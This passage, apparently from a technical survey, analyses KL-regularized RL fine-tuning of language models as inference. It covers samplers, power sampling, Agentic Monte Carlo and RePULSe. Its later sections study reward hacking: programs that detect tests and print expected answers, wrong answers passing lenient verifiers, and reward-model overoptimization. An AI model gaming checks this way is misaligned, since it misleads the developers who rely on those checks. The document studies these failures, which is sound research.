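Everything in the brackets is easy to estimate from the policy's own samples, so the hard part is estimating Z. The average weight in a batch estimates Z, but the logarithm of that estimate is too low on average, because small batches often miss the rare texts with large weights. If one text in the batch is an exact sample from the target, the logarithm is too high on average. log Z lies between these two averages, and both approach it as the batch grows.

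The five-output example shows the effect with plain importance sampling from the base model. At β = 1, log Z is 0.620. Batches of one sample give average lower and upper bounds of 0.500 and 0.731, and batches of two give 0.560 and 0.676.

The upper bound requires an exact sample from the target. Rejection sampling can produce one if successes are not too rare, but some tasks allow a method that takes less computation. To test infilling, where a model writes a beginning for a given ending, Zhao and colleagues had the base model write 25 tokens and treated the last ten as the given ending. The first 15 were then an exact sample from the target for that ending.

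They compared PPO, which minimizes reverse KL, with DPG, which minimizes forward KL, and with twist-guided proposals. Lower numbers are better:

| Task and direction | PPO | DPG | Twist-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories, KL(model‖target) | 0.98 | 1.09 | 1.11 |
| Toxic stories, KL(target‖model) | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.07 |
| One-star reviews, KL(model‖target) | 1.04 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| One-star reviews, KL(target‖model) | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
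| Infilling, KL(model‖target) | 19.37 | 13.27 | 23.93 |
| Infilling, KL(target‖model) | 14.07 | 4.90 | 8.87 |

None of these models reached its target. On toxic stories, PPO came closest in the KL direction it minimizes, but a typical text was still about 2.7 times as likely under the trained model as under the target. On infilling, DPG did much better than PPO even in the KL direction that PPO minimizes. If the two methods trained similar networks, PPO failed to find a better policy that was available. DPG had an advantage on this task because it could train on exact samples from the target. For reviews, PPO's results are too uncertain to draw the same conclusion. All the models were small, so these measurements are weak evidence about the size of the gap in a large RLHF run.

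### How far sharpening goes

If RL mostly makes a model's likely solutions more likely, a sampler might achieve the same effect without any reward. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, test this by sampling from the power distribution, which is proportional to π0(x)^α. This distribution is the optimum of KL-regularized RL with reward log π0(x) and β = 1/(α − 1), so their choice of α = 4 corresponds to β = 1/3.

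Lowering the sampling temperature has a different effect because it sharpens each token's probabilities without accounting for the tokens that could follow. Suppose a model can write three texts, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the last two share their first token. At α = 4, the power distribution gives the first text a probability of 61%. Sampling at the corresponding temperature of 1/4 produces it only 16% of the time, because the first token shared by the other two texts has a probability of 0.6.

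Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a Markov chain method that repeatedly revises a draft. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random earlier point, and rewrites everything after it. It accepts the new draft x′ in place of x with probability

min( 1, (π0(x′)/π0(x))^α · q(x | x′)/q(x′ | x) )

where q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. After ten attempts, it adds the next block. Because the formula uses only ratios, Z is not needed. These rewrites make sampling about 8.8 times as expensive in tokens as ordinary generation.

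They compared the method with GRPO models trained on maths problems, using a maths benchmark (MATH500) and a programming benchmark (HumanEval):

| Model and benchmark | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
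| Qwen2.5-7B, programming | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |

On maths, power sampling recovered about 87% of GRPO's gain, but lowering the temperature alone recovered 67% for the first model and 54% for the second. When Karan and Du allowed many attempts per maths problem, power sampling did about as well as the base model, while GRPO did worse.

Later results are less favourable to power sampling. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and compared the result with power sampling from the base model. On MATH500, ordinary sampling scored 71.1%, power sampling 73.5% and the RL model 84.4%. Their ordinary sampling already used a temperature of 0.6, which accounts for some of the difference from Karan and Du's results. On the harder AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, ordinary sampling averaged 9.8%, power sampling 11.7% and the RL model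 23.0%, while always choosing the most likely token scored 15.0%. Across their AIME tests, power sampling also raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%.

These failures do not show that RL does more than reweight the base model. The power distribution does not depend on the reward, whereas the target for a correctness reward favours correct solutions even when the base model finds them unlikely. If a model has one wrong solution with probability 0.4 and four different correct ones with probability 0.15 each, it is right 60% of the time. Sharpening with α = 4 reduces this to 7%. This would also ruin a majority vote over several samples. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) warns that pass@k is a poor guide to how well such voting works.

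### A bad target hidden by a bad sampler

Samplers that don't reach the power distribution may not show whether it is a good target. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports accuracy comparable to the Markov chain method at 7 to 40 times the speed. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found that neither method converges with a practical amount of computation. In a Power-SMC run with 64 parallel texts, a handful soon had nearly all the weight, and the final texts came from only six distinct openings. A cruder method, which kept and copied the four most likely of 16 unfinished texts every 64 tokens, scored 70.0% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, against 70.6% for Power-SMC.

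Talwar and colleagues then fine-tuned models toward the power distribution with KL-regularized RL. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed to extremely short answers. Every additional token lowers a text's probability, so sharpening favours short texts. For example, a ten-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.5 is 37 times as likely under the base model as a 100-token solution whose tokens each have probability 0.9. At α = 4, it is about 1.8 million times as likely. Training with reverse KL may have exaggerated the collapse, but the preference for short texts comes from the target. The samplers had worked better because their output never came close to the target distribution.

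The instruction-tuned version, which had learned to write answers of a reasonable length, did not collapse. It scored 78.4% on MATH500 after this training, compared with 76.9% with Power-SMC and 75.4% with low-temperature sampling. Phi-3.5-mini, a smaller Microsoft model, did worse with this training than with Power-SMC.

Experiments by Zhang, Lu and colleagues also provide a rough check on RL. Their RL model consistently opened its AIME solutions with "Alright", while the base model's openings varied widely. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%. By the lookahead formula, the filtered model should use this opening only about 1.3 times as often as the base model, although the ratio will differ between problems. The RL model used it far more often than that. Either the objective did not determine the choice of opening, as is the case at β =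 0, or training missed its target.

### Agents that nobody outside can train

Many of the strongest models are available only through a company's interface, so outside developers cannot change their parameters. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (AMC) applies SMC to agents built on such models. The unchanged model proposes each action, and a smaller network, trained on the agent's past attempts, predicts future reward. At a few chosen steps, the program copies promising attempts and drops others. AMC only approximates the posterior, because the network predicts the average future reward, while the exact weights require an average of exponentiated reward.

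The main comparison is with best-of-15, which runs 15 independent attempts and keeps the one with the highest reward. AMC also runs 15 attempts and keeps the best. Scores are average rewards on simulated shopping, science experiments and crafting:

| Agent and task | One attempt | Best of 15 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, shopping | 0.113 | 0.403 | 0.488 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, science | 0.250 | 0.616 | 0.673 |
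| GPT-4.1-mini, crafting | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.852 |
| GPT-5.1, shopping | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| GPT-5.1, science | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| GPT-5.1, crafting | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

Most of the improvement over a single attempt comes from having 15 attempts to choose from. On crafting, GPT-5.1 did worse with AMC, possibly because the program dropped attempts that would have succeeded. GPT-4.1-mini with AMC beat GPT-5.1 with best-of-15 on science and cost $0.06 instead of $0.18. On the other two tasks, it came close for less than half the price.

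With 25 attempts, AMC overtook published GRPO results on science using the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its experiments ran on two desktop graphics cards, while the GRPO runs needed eight data-centre ones. However, this comparison doesn't show whether GRPO reached the posterior, because AMC's score is the highest reward among many attempts, which is normally higher than the reward of a single sample from the posterior.

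### Looking for the worst outputs

Inference can also find outputs that a developer wants to eliminate. Ordinary RL directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the policy happens to produce it, so progress slows as bad outputs become rare. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* introduces RePULSe, which trains a second model to sample from a target that favours low rewards:

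πθ(x) · exp(−b · r(x)) / Z, where b is positive

RePULSe then lowers the policy's probability of those samples, alongside ordinary RL. It trains the second model with a forward-KL objective because, if that model missed a whole type of bad output, this step would not lower the policy's probability of that type.

In a small test, DistilGPT2 completed "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of output containing a listed bad word. PPO and REINFORCE lowered this probability quickly at first and then made little further progress, while RePULSe lowered it much further. With no KL penalty, the optimal policy would give these outputs no probability unless one of them earned the highest reward. PPO and REINFORCE had therefore slowed before reaching the optimum, but this was hard to see from their average reward, which was nearly the same as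 RePULSe's.

The larger tests used models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters and included a KL penalty. RePULSe needs about twice as much computation per step, so the researchers gave every method the same total number of samples, which left RePULSe with half as many policy updates. It still achieved a better trade-off between average penalized reward and the frequency of very low rewards, most clearly where such outputs were already rare. Models trained with it also appeared to resist automated attacks better, but that test used only ten prompts. With weaker KL penalties, where training takes longer to converge, RePULSe fell well behind methods that made twice as many updates.

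RePULSe's extra term also changes the objective, so its ideal policy may give bad outputs less probability than π* does. The larger tests therefore don't show how much of the improvement comes from getting closer to π* and how much comes from changing the target.

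## Is it still reinforcement learning?

Developers can sample from the target distribution without any reinforcement learning, and GDC trains toward a target by minimizing a divergence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley therefore doubt that RL is the right framework for fine-tuning language models. They support this with what they call a double dissociation argument, a term from neuropsychology. If one patient has lost ability A but kept B, and another has lost B but kept A, the two abilities are probably separate. Their version runs as follows:

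1. Maximizing reward without minimizing a divergence from some target produces degenerate text.
2. Minimizing such a divergence without RL works well.
3. KL-regularized RL does both, so its success comes from minimizing the divergence.

On this account, KL-regularized fine-tuning can also be described as RL, because the KL penalty can be counted as part of the reward. That description does not explain why to choose that reward, and it does not cover GDC, which averages over texts sampled from the target distribution instead of from the policy.

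### Reward without a penalty

The GPT-2 model that filled its texts with "Paris" supports the claim that training on reward alone leads to degenerate text. But maximizing reward requires this only when a single output has the highest reward, which is rarely the case when a checker marks answers right or wrong.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, describes a large training run without the KL penalty. The team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 17,000 maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They dropped the penalty because a model learning to reason at length may have to move far from its starting point. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from near 0% to 50%. DeepSeek had reached 47% from the same base model with twice as many training steps.

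The team's first attempt, an ordinary GRPO run, reached only 30%. Entropy fell quickly, and the responses to some problems became nearly identical. The team fixed this by changing how the RL algorithm clips updates. In each update, PPO and GRPO stop pushing up a token's probability once it has risen by 20%. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1. Raising the limit to 28% gave rare tokens more room and kept entropy higher. Other changes contributed more to the final score, such as skipping problems on which the sampled responses were all right or all wrong. The team measured these changes one after another but did not measure the effect of removing the penalty, so their result shows that a model can score well without the penalty, but not how much removing it helped.

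The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* shows a similar run with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and β = 0. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed while the KL divergence from the base model rose and then fluctuated. The lecture presents this as a healthy pattern.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as failure. A model that writes the same sentence 10,000 times is useless for generating varied text, but one that always gives the same correct solution to a maths problem may be all that its users need. Training without a KL penalty often reduces the number of problems a model can solve when given many attempts, but "degenerate" is a poor description of a model whose score rose from near 0% to 50%.

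### Matching a distribution without RL

Korbak, Perez and Buckley's evidence for the other premise came mainly from GDC experiments with small models and simple constraints. The later Lean experiments, which applied α-DPG to a 7-billion-parameter model, are better evidence that the approach can work.

The phrase "without RL" also needs qualification. DPG does not maximize expected reward, but its updates have the same form as REINFORCE's. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues borrow the baseline from RL and suggest also borrowing learned value functions and limits on update size. Ordinary supervised training is a clearer case of distribution matching without RL, since it minimizes the forward KL from the distribution of its examples. But it needs examples of the desired outputs, which a reward function does not supply.

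Minimizing a divergence does not prevent degeneration by itself. If a uniform distribution replaces the base model, the KL penalty becomes an entropy bonus, as Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues note. Training with this bonus therefore also minimizes the divergence from a target distribution, one proportional to exp(r(x)/β). When Ziegler and colleagues replaced their penalty with such a bonus, the model wrote gibberish. With the original penalty, the text stayed readable because the target included the base model, which is just as clear when we write the objective as reward minus a penalty.

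### One objective under two names

No experiment can separate reward maximization from divergence minimization in KL-regularized RL, because the objective equals β · (log Z − KL(πθ‖π*)), so raising it is the same as reducing the divergence. The available comparisons use different objectives, since REINFORCE leaves out the base model and GDC uses the forward KL. A defender of the RL description can accept every result and say that plain reward left out something people wanted, such as fluency.

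KL-regularized fine-tuning still differs from ordinary RL in its optimal policy. In ordinary RL, as O'Donoghue and colleagues point out, some deterministic policy is always optimal when the environment and its rewards are known. The KL-regularized optimum gives every output some probability, and no fixed reward in ordinary RL can make such a policy the only optimum.

The five-output example shows why. At β = 1, counting the penalty as part of the reward gives each output x a reward of r(x) − log(πθ(x)/π0(x)). When the policy matches the target, the reward is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62 for a correct output and 0 + 0.62 = 0.62 for an incorrect one. If we froze these rewards, every policy would have an average reward of 0.62, even one that was always wrong. The target is the unique optimum only because an output's reward falls as the policy produces it more often.

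Researchers have nevertheless long studied such objectives as a branch of RL. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, calls the version with an entropy bonus "maximum entropy reinforcement learning" and treats it as a generalization of the standard problem. Whether KL-regularized fine-tuning counts as RL depends partly on how broadly we use the term.

### Should the policy be random?

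When Korbak posted the argument online, some readers doubted that convergence on one output was a problem. They argued that if one output is best by every standard that matters, the model should produce it. A random choice among outputs cannot have a higher expected reward than the best one, because its expected reward is an average over the options. If people want variety, they argued, developers should include it in the reward.

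Suppose that method A solves 60% of a class of problems, method B solves the other 40%, and the model cannot distinguish the two groups. With one attempt, it should always use A. With two independent attempts, always using A still solves 60%, but choosing A with probability 0.6 each time solves 76%. If the second attempt can depend on the result of the first, the model can switch to B whenever A fails and solve every problem without randomness.

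The KL penalty gives two separate copies the right 60–40 mix of methods A and B only by luck or careful tuning. If the reward is success on a single attempt and the base model uses each method half the time, β must be about 0.49. If the base model already uses A 90% of the time, no positive β works, because the reward pushes A's share even higher. An objective that rewards at least one success in two attempts gives the 60–40 mix regardless of how often the base model uses each method.

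In *Aligning language models at Anthropic*, a page of collected posts and comments, Korbak replies that web text may have value of its own because it contains human knowledge, reasoning and values. Fine-tuning would then only have to adjust a distribution that is already roughly right, and the reward model would need to be accurate only on text similar to web text. This reason for keeping the penalty depends on the reward being imperfect, whereas the paper held that collapse would be bad even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

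### Keeping change slow

Another objection was that the penalty mainly slows changes to the policy. A reward model is most accurate on texts like those it was trained on. If the policy changes slowly, it keeps exploring, and developers have time to collect new judgments and update the reward model. On this view, any method that limits change would work, including early stopping or well-tuned clipping in PPO.

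The rule by which Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training fits this view:

β ← β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

where e is the relative gap between the actual and desired divergence, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2. β could therefore change by at most 2% per update, and about 35 updates in the same direction would double it. A statistician who discounted the evidence whenever a conclusion moved too far from the prior would not be following Bayes' rule. However, if β settles down, the optimum again has the form π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β)/Z, with a value of β that gives the desired divergence.

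Korbak answers that early stopping and clipping act as implicit KL penalties, so they too can count as ways of updating a prior. This is plausible for early stopping, since the amount of training can play the role of 1/β. But clipping limits each update relative to the latest policy, so with DAPO's limit of 28%, a token's probability could grow a thousandfold in 28 rounds of sampling.

The reply also weakens the double dissociation. The REINFORCE runs that collapsed started from GPT-2 and took a finite number of small steps. If starting from a prior and limiting change is enough to count as divergence minimization, those runs were also minimizing a divergence, and they are no longer evidence of what happens without it.

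Korbak acknowledges that poor exploration can make collapse worse but argues that "the optimal policy itself is the problem." This is true when the reward has a single best output, but not when the reward is simply right or wrong.

### A decision-maker or a model of text

Readers also asked about models that search the web, call programs or talk with people. These models must choose actions in situations they only partly control, and Korbak accepts that RL was designed for this problem. A policy for this setting is a collection of distributions, one for each situation, and we may want each distribution to collapse onto the best action.

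According to Korbak, the choice between the two views depends on whether we want "a decision-maker acting in a world" or a model of a distribution over texts. Staying close to the base model may have only instrumental value if language training is just a step toward building a decision-maker, but staying close to human text may be valuable in itself if we want a conversational source of knowledge and common sense.

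The same system can fall on both sides of this distinction. An assistant may write a poem, where variety matters, and then book a flight, where it should choose the best available option. Developers could use different rewards or penalties for the two tasks without deciding which side the model as a whole falls on.

### A gamble

Random outcomes also create a mathematical difference. In an earlier example, the target strongly favoured a token that occasionally led to a high reward over one that always led to a moderate reward. This was correct because the model writes the continuations itself and can learn to write high-reward ones nearly every time.

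Now let the same numbers describe two actions in an environment. The safe action always pays 0.5, while the gamble pays 1 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. The base model chooses each action half the time. A history consists of an action and its outcome. Multiplying the probability of each history by exp(reward/0.1) gives:

| History | Probability under the base model | Factor | Product | Share after reweighting |
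|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.50 | 148 | 74.2 | 6.3% |
| Gamble and win | 0.05 | 22,026 | 1,101.3 | 93.7% |
| Gamble and lose | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.04% |

In the reweighted distribution, the agent nearly always gambles and nearly always wins. An agent can learn to gamble more often, but it cannot change the odds. The next table compares what the reweighting promises with what real policies achieve:

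| | Chance of gambling | Wins per gamble | Average reward | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Reweighted histories | 93.7% | 99.96% | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Real policy that gambles as often | 93.7% | 10% | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Best real policy | 1.8% | 10% | 0.49 | 0.43 |

A policy that copies the posterior's choice of action earns less than half as much as the untrained model. Levine describes such behaviour as risk-seeking. The inference treats the agent as if it could change the environment's odds, with a penalty that grows as they move further from the true ones. An agent with that power would sensibly take the gamble and remove the bad outcomes.

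Levine's remedy is to restrict the approximation. Write p(o | a) for the true probability of outcome o after action a. The approximating distribution must have the form π(a) · p(o | a), so training can change the choice of action but not the odds. Its KL divergence from the reweighted histories is

E[log(π(a) · p(o | a)) − log(π0(a) · p(o | a)) − r/β] + log Z

The two p(o | a) terms cancel, leaving

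KL(π‖π0) − E[r]/β + log Z

Minimizing this is ordinary KL-regularized RL, with the penalty applied only to the agent's actions. The optimum is

π(a) ∝ π0(a) · exp(average reward of a/β)

The safe action now gets a factor of e⁵ and the gamble a factor of e¹, so the agent gambles 1.8% of the time. In a history with many steps, the same correction applies at each step, and an action's value depends on the plain average of the values that may follow. Even the best policy remains 2.7 nats from the reweighted histories.

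This remedy depends on the reverse KL. Under the same restriction on the odds, the policy that minimizes the forward KL copies the posterior's action probabilities, so here it gambles 93.7% of the time. DPG would therefore learn to gamble if a developer applied it to whole histories without correcting for luck. Contrary to the double dissociation argument, minimizing a divergence without RL's objective does not work well in this setting.

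Right-or-wrong rewards cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose an agent chooses equally between a tool that works 90% of the time and one that works 30% of the time, and a developer trains it to imitate only its successful runs. Three quarters of those runs used the better tool, so the trained agent succeeds 75% of the time. It would succeed 90% of the time if it always used the better tool. If the runs contained only text written by the agent, a perfect imitation of the successful ones would always succeed.

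*Agentic Monte Carlo* includes the environment's behaviour in what it calls the policy, so its exact posterior also reweights the environment's random outcomes. This is harmless when a program can run many attempts in a simulator and keep the best. With 15 tries at the gamble, an agent wins at least once 79% of the time, so gambling is the better choice. But an agent that has spent real money cannot discard a failed attempt. The method's value network predicts average future reward, so its estimates are less optimistic about lucky outcomes than those of exact inference.

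### What the redescription adds

Treating fine-tuning as inference has led to methods that are not obvious when it is treated as reward maximization. *Agentic Monte Carlo* samples from agents whose parameters users cannot change, and GDC controls averages over many outputs.

A policy's divergence from the target is also a useful measure. In the five-output example, the KL-regularized objective prefers the filtered model to a policy that always gives output 1 by only 1.609β, which is easy to overlook when β is small. Dymetman points out that their divergences from the target differ by 1.609 nats at every β. The first difference is β times the second, so they contain the same information, but the second makes the loss of variety plain even when the expected reward is perfect.

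Korbak thinks the larger benefit is that people might start to examine the target distribution, which they rarely write down and analyse. General research is likely to produce better sampling and training algorithms, while deciding what distribution a model should have is more specific to alignment. The inference view makes this decision easier to see, but it does not change the optimum. Developers who dislike the distribution implied by a reward, a base model and a value of β have to change at least one of the three.

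## What the prior guarantees when the reward is wrong

The reward is the component of the target distribution most likely to be wrong, and developers rely on the KL penalty to limit the damage. We can calculate part of this protection exactly, but the rest depends on how the reward is wrong and what the base model already does.

### How likely can a rare event become?

Let E be a set of outputs that nobody wants, such as programs with a hidden security flaw. If every reward lies between 0 and R, then exp(r(x)/β) is at most exp(R/β), and Z is at least 1. Therefore

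π*(E) ≤ π0(E) · exp(R/β)

This bound holds for every reward function in that range, however wrong. Suppose E has a probability of one in a million under the base model and R is 1. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, so the target gives E a probability of at most 0.022. At β = 0.05, the factor is about 485 million and the bound exceeds 1, so it does not limit E's probability. In the worst case, where outputs in E have reward 1 and all others have reward 0, the target at β = 0.05 produces E 99.8% of the time.

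Filtering can multiply an event's probability by at most 1/π0(correct), where π0(correct) is the probability that an output of the base model passes the check. If half of the outputs pass, no event can more than double in probability. If only one in 10,000 passes, an event can become 10,000 times as likely, so this protection is weakest on hard problems. Suppose a base model solves a programming task once in 50,000 attempts, and once in 10,000 attempts writes code that only detects the tests and prints the expected answers. Both kinds of program pass, so 83% of the filtered model's programs print the expected answers without solving the task.

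These two bounds apply to the exact target and the exact filtered model, and trained models usually match neither. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use an inequality that covers any policy. For any function f,

(average of f under the policy) ≤ KL(πθ‖π0) + log(average of exp(f) under the base model)

Write q for π0(E), and let f be log(1/q) on E and 0 elsewhere. The left side is then πθ(E) · log(1/q). On the right, E contributes q · (1/q) = 1 to the average of exp(f), and all other outputs together contribute at most 1. Therefore

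πθ(E) ≤ (KL(πθ‖π0) + log 2) / log(1/q)

The coin formula from the section on the optimum gives the exact maximum. For an event with a base probability of one in a million:

| KL(πθ‖π0), in nats | Bound on the event's probability | Exact maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.057 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

A divergence of 1 nat therefore allows an event with a base probability q of one in a million to happen almost a tenth of the time. The bound falls slowly for rarer events because it depends on the logarithm of q. When q is one in a trillion, the bound at 1 nat is still 0.06.

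The bound holds however the model was trained, even without a KL penalty, as long as someone measures its divergence from the base model. With a penalty, β also limits the divergence. If a policy scores at least as well as the base model on the penalized objective, its divergence is at most R/β, because beyond that the penalty would exceed any possible gain in reward. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 10 nats. This gives an upper bound of 0.77, compared with 0.022 for the exact optimum at the same β.

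The guarantee is even weaker in practice. Developers usually report the average divergence over many prompts, which can be 1 nat even if the divergence is 20 nats on one prompt in twenty. They also need to know q, but they can't estimate a one-in-a-million probability from 10,000 samples, and more samples won't help if the flaw is hard to recognize.

### Wrong answers that pass the check

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study a checker that accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Correct responses and hacks earn the same reward, so the target distribution keeps the base model's odds between them on each prompt. If 47% of the base model's responses are correct and 20% are hacks, keeping only the accepted responses gives a model that produces 70% correct responses and 30% hacks. Both rates rise by the same factor, so hacks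 don't displace correct responses.

Training may not preserve these odds. Moya and colleagues analyse an idealized training process with no sampling noise and no KL penalty, and find two influences on the share of hacks among accepted responses. The first always raises the share and strengthens as hacks spread, because hacks contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share. The second can raise or lower it, because a parameter change that makes correct responses more likely relative to rejected ones may also make hacks more or less likely relative to correct ones.

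They tested this on a small artificial policy with four adjustable parameters, starting from the percentages above and varying only the features of the rejected responses. Correctness rose throughout training in one version, rose and then fell in another, and began to fall almost immediately in a third. The base model's odds were the same each time, so here too the target predicted the trained policy poorly.

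A KL penalty would resist changes to these odds, including improvements. In an example from the same paper, a policy has learned to favour the correct one of two accepted responses, and a penalty makes the policy worse by restoring the original ratio. Moya and colleagues prove that no correction based only on the training record can guarantee fewer hacks without also risking fewer correct responses. Swapping the labels "correct" and "hack" on the accepted responses would leave every reward, gradient and penalty the same, so some information about correctness has to come from elsewhere. When Moya and colleagues added audits that revealed whether some accepted responses were correct, a language model whose correctness had been falling began to improve.

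*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measures how a lenient checker affects training on tasks where a program can also compute the exact reward, including whether the model reached its decision for the right reason. Training with a lenient checker led to a lower true reward than training on the exact reward in every replication run, and the difference was significant in most of them.

### Overoptimization

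*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the best-known measurements of a policy exploiting a learned reward. Gao and colleagues used one reward model in place of human judgment, trained proxy reward models on its preferences, and then optimized language models against the proxies. As the KL divergence from the base model grew, the first reward model's score initially rose in proportion to √KL, then levelled off and fell.

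*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits methods like DPO. With d = √KL and constants a and b, the formula is

true reward = d · (a − b · log d)

That paper measured quality by GPT-4's preferences. A quadratic in d fit about equally well, so the data are stronger evidence that quality rises and then falls than that it follows this particular formula.

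Aouad and colleagues ask how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the developer has M comparisons. If p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt and K is the policy's divergence from the base model, then

gain in true reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The part with K is the square-root rule from the section on evidence, and the part with M is a ceiling set by the data. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), further divergence may raise the proxy reward but cannot raise this limit on the true reward. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats of divergence. The theorem explains why the true reward levels off but not why it falls, because the theorem's proxy makes the best possible use of the data.

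Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true rewards and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. They optimized each proxy by picking the best of up to 8,192 samples, or by reweighting the samples by exponentiated reward, which approximates π* directly. The highest true reward grew roughly as √log M, much more slowly than √M. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as √log M. They did not train policies or use human labels, so the result describes approximate targets rather than the models that training would produce.

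The KL divergence alone doesn't show whether a policy has overoptimized its reward. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes training Pythia models with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. At similar divergences from the base model, the 2.8-billion-parameter model had severely overoptimized its reward while the 1-billion-parameter model had not. Well-tuned runs with a KL penalty stayed close to the base model.

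### When no posterior exists

The bound on π*(E) requires a highest possible reward. Without one, even a tiny divergence can leave room for an enormous proxy reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for heavy-tailed rewards, meaning that the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential:

exp(a · t) · P(reward > t) → ∞ as t grows, for every a > 0

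Suppose that under the base model, the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³ for every t above 1. The average reward is then 1.5, and the probability of a reward above a million is 10⁻¹⁸. If fine-tuning raises that probability to 1 in 100,000 without changing the relative odds among outputs above the threshold or among those below it, the average reward rises to about 16.5, but the KL divergence from the base model is only 0.0003 nats. If we repeat this with higher thresholds t, and the new probability of exceeding t shrinks a little more slowly than 1/t, the average reward grows without limit while the divergence approaches zero.

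If these extreme scores are errors, the policy's higher reward reflects no real improvement. The policy behaves like the base model 99,999 times out of 100,000 and otherwise writes something whose score is far too high. Kwa and colleagues call this failure to improve "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. The term does not imply that the policy does serious harm.

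A heavy tail also makes Z infinite. Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the base model, so it is at least exp(t/β) · P(reward > t) for every t, and that product is unbounded by the definition of a heavy tail. A larger β made Z finite in the earlier example, where the reward was the length of the text, but no β does so for a heavy-tailed reward. There is then no posterior and no optimal policy, only a sequence of policies that score ever higher on the regularized objective. In practice, a limit on text length makes the number of possible outputs finite, and therefore Z too, but a few vastly overrated texts could still hold nearly all of the target's probability.

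Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's rewards for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed, and so light-tailed. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. The team also searched for strings with extreme rewards, and a policy that used the best one 1% of the time would diverge from the Llama model by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. For the same divergence, a filter could keep only the best of about every 630,000 ordinary texts. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so it does not rule out worse ones.

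With light tails, the outcome depends on whether the error is related to true quality. Let the reward be V + X, where V is the true quality and X is the error. If V and X are independent under the base model, the target reweights quality exactly as it would without the error, because exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). If they are also normally distributed with the same variance, half of every gain in reward is a gain in true quality, however small β becomes, so overoptimization should never occur.

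It does occur, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that this is because the error depends on quality. In their example, the error averages zero at every level of quality but varies only for outputs within one standard deviation of average quality. Very high scores then come from mediocre outputs that the reward model overrates. As the score threshold rises, average quality levels off at one standard deviation above the mean. (The paper puts the limit at the mean, but with a normal distribution, very high scores come mostly from outputs near the top of the range.) They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works.

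A commenter on the forum post *catastrophic goodhart in rl with kl penalty* objected that true quality may be as heavy-tailed as the error, so extreme scores might reflect real value. The commenter added that one can justify almost any prediction without assuming that quality and error are independent. The heavy-tail problem does not arise when rewards can only be 0 or 1, since they have no tail. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) points out that with bounded rewards, the risk of reward hacking depends on how the base model's outputs are distributed near the maximum score.

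### A base model that imitates people

So far, the standard of safety has been the base model's probabilities. But developers usually trust the people who wrote the model's training text, rather than the model itself. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can stay close to a model that imitates people and still end up far from the people themselves.

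Suppose that people never take a certain action, but the imitator cannot rule it out and gives it a probability of 1%. The imitator is still well trained, since KL(people‖imitator) is only 0.01 nats. A policy within 1 nat of the imitator can take the action about 36% of the time, and KL(policy‖people) is then infinite because people never take it.

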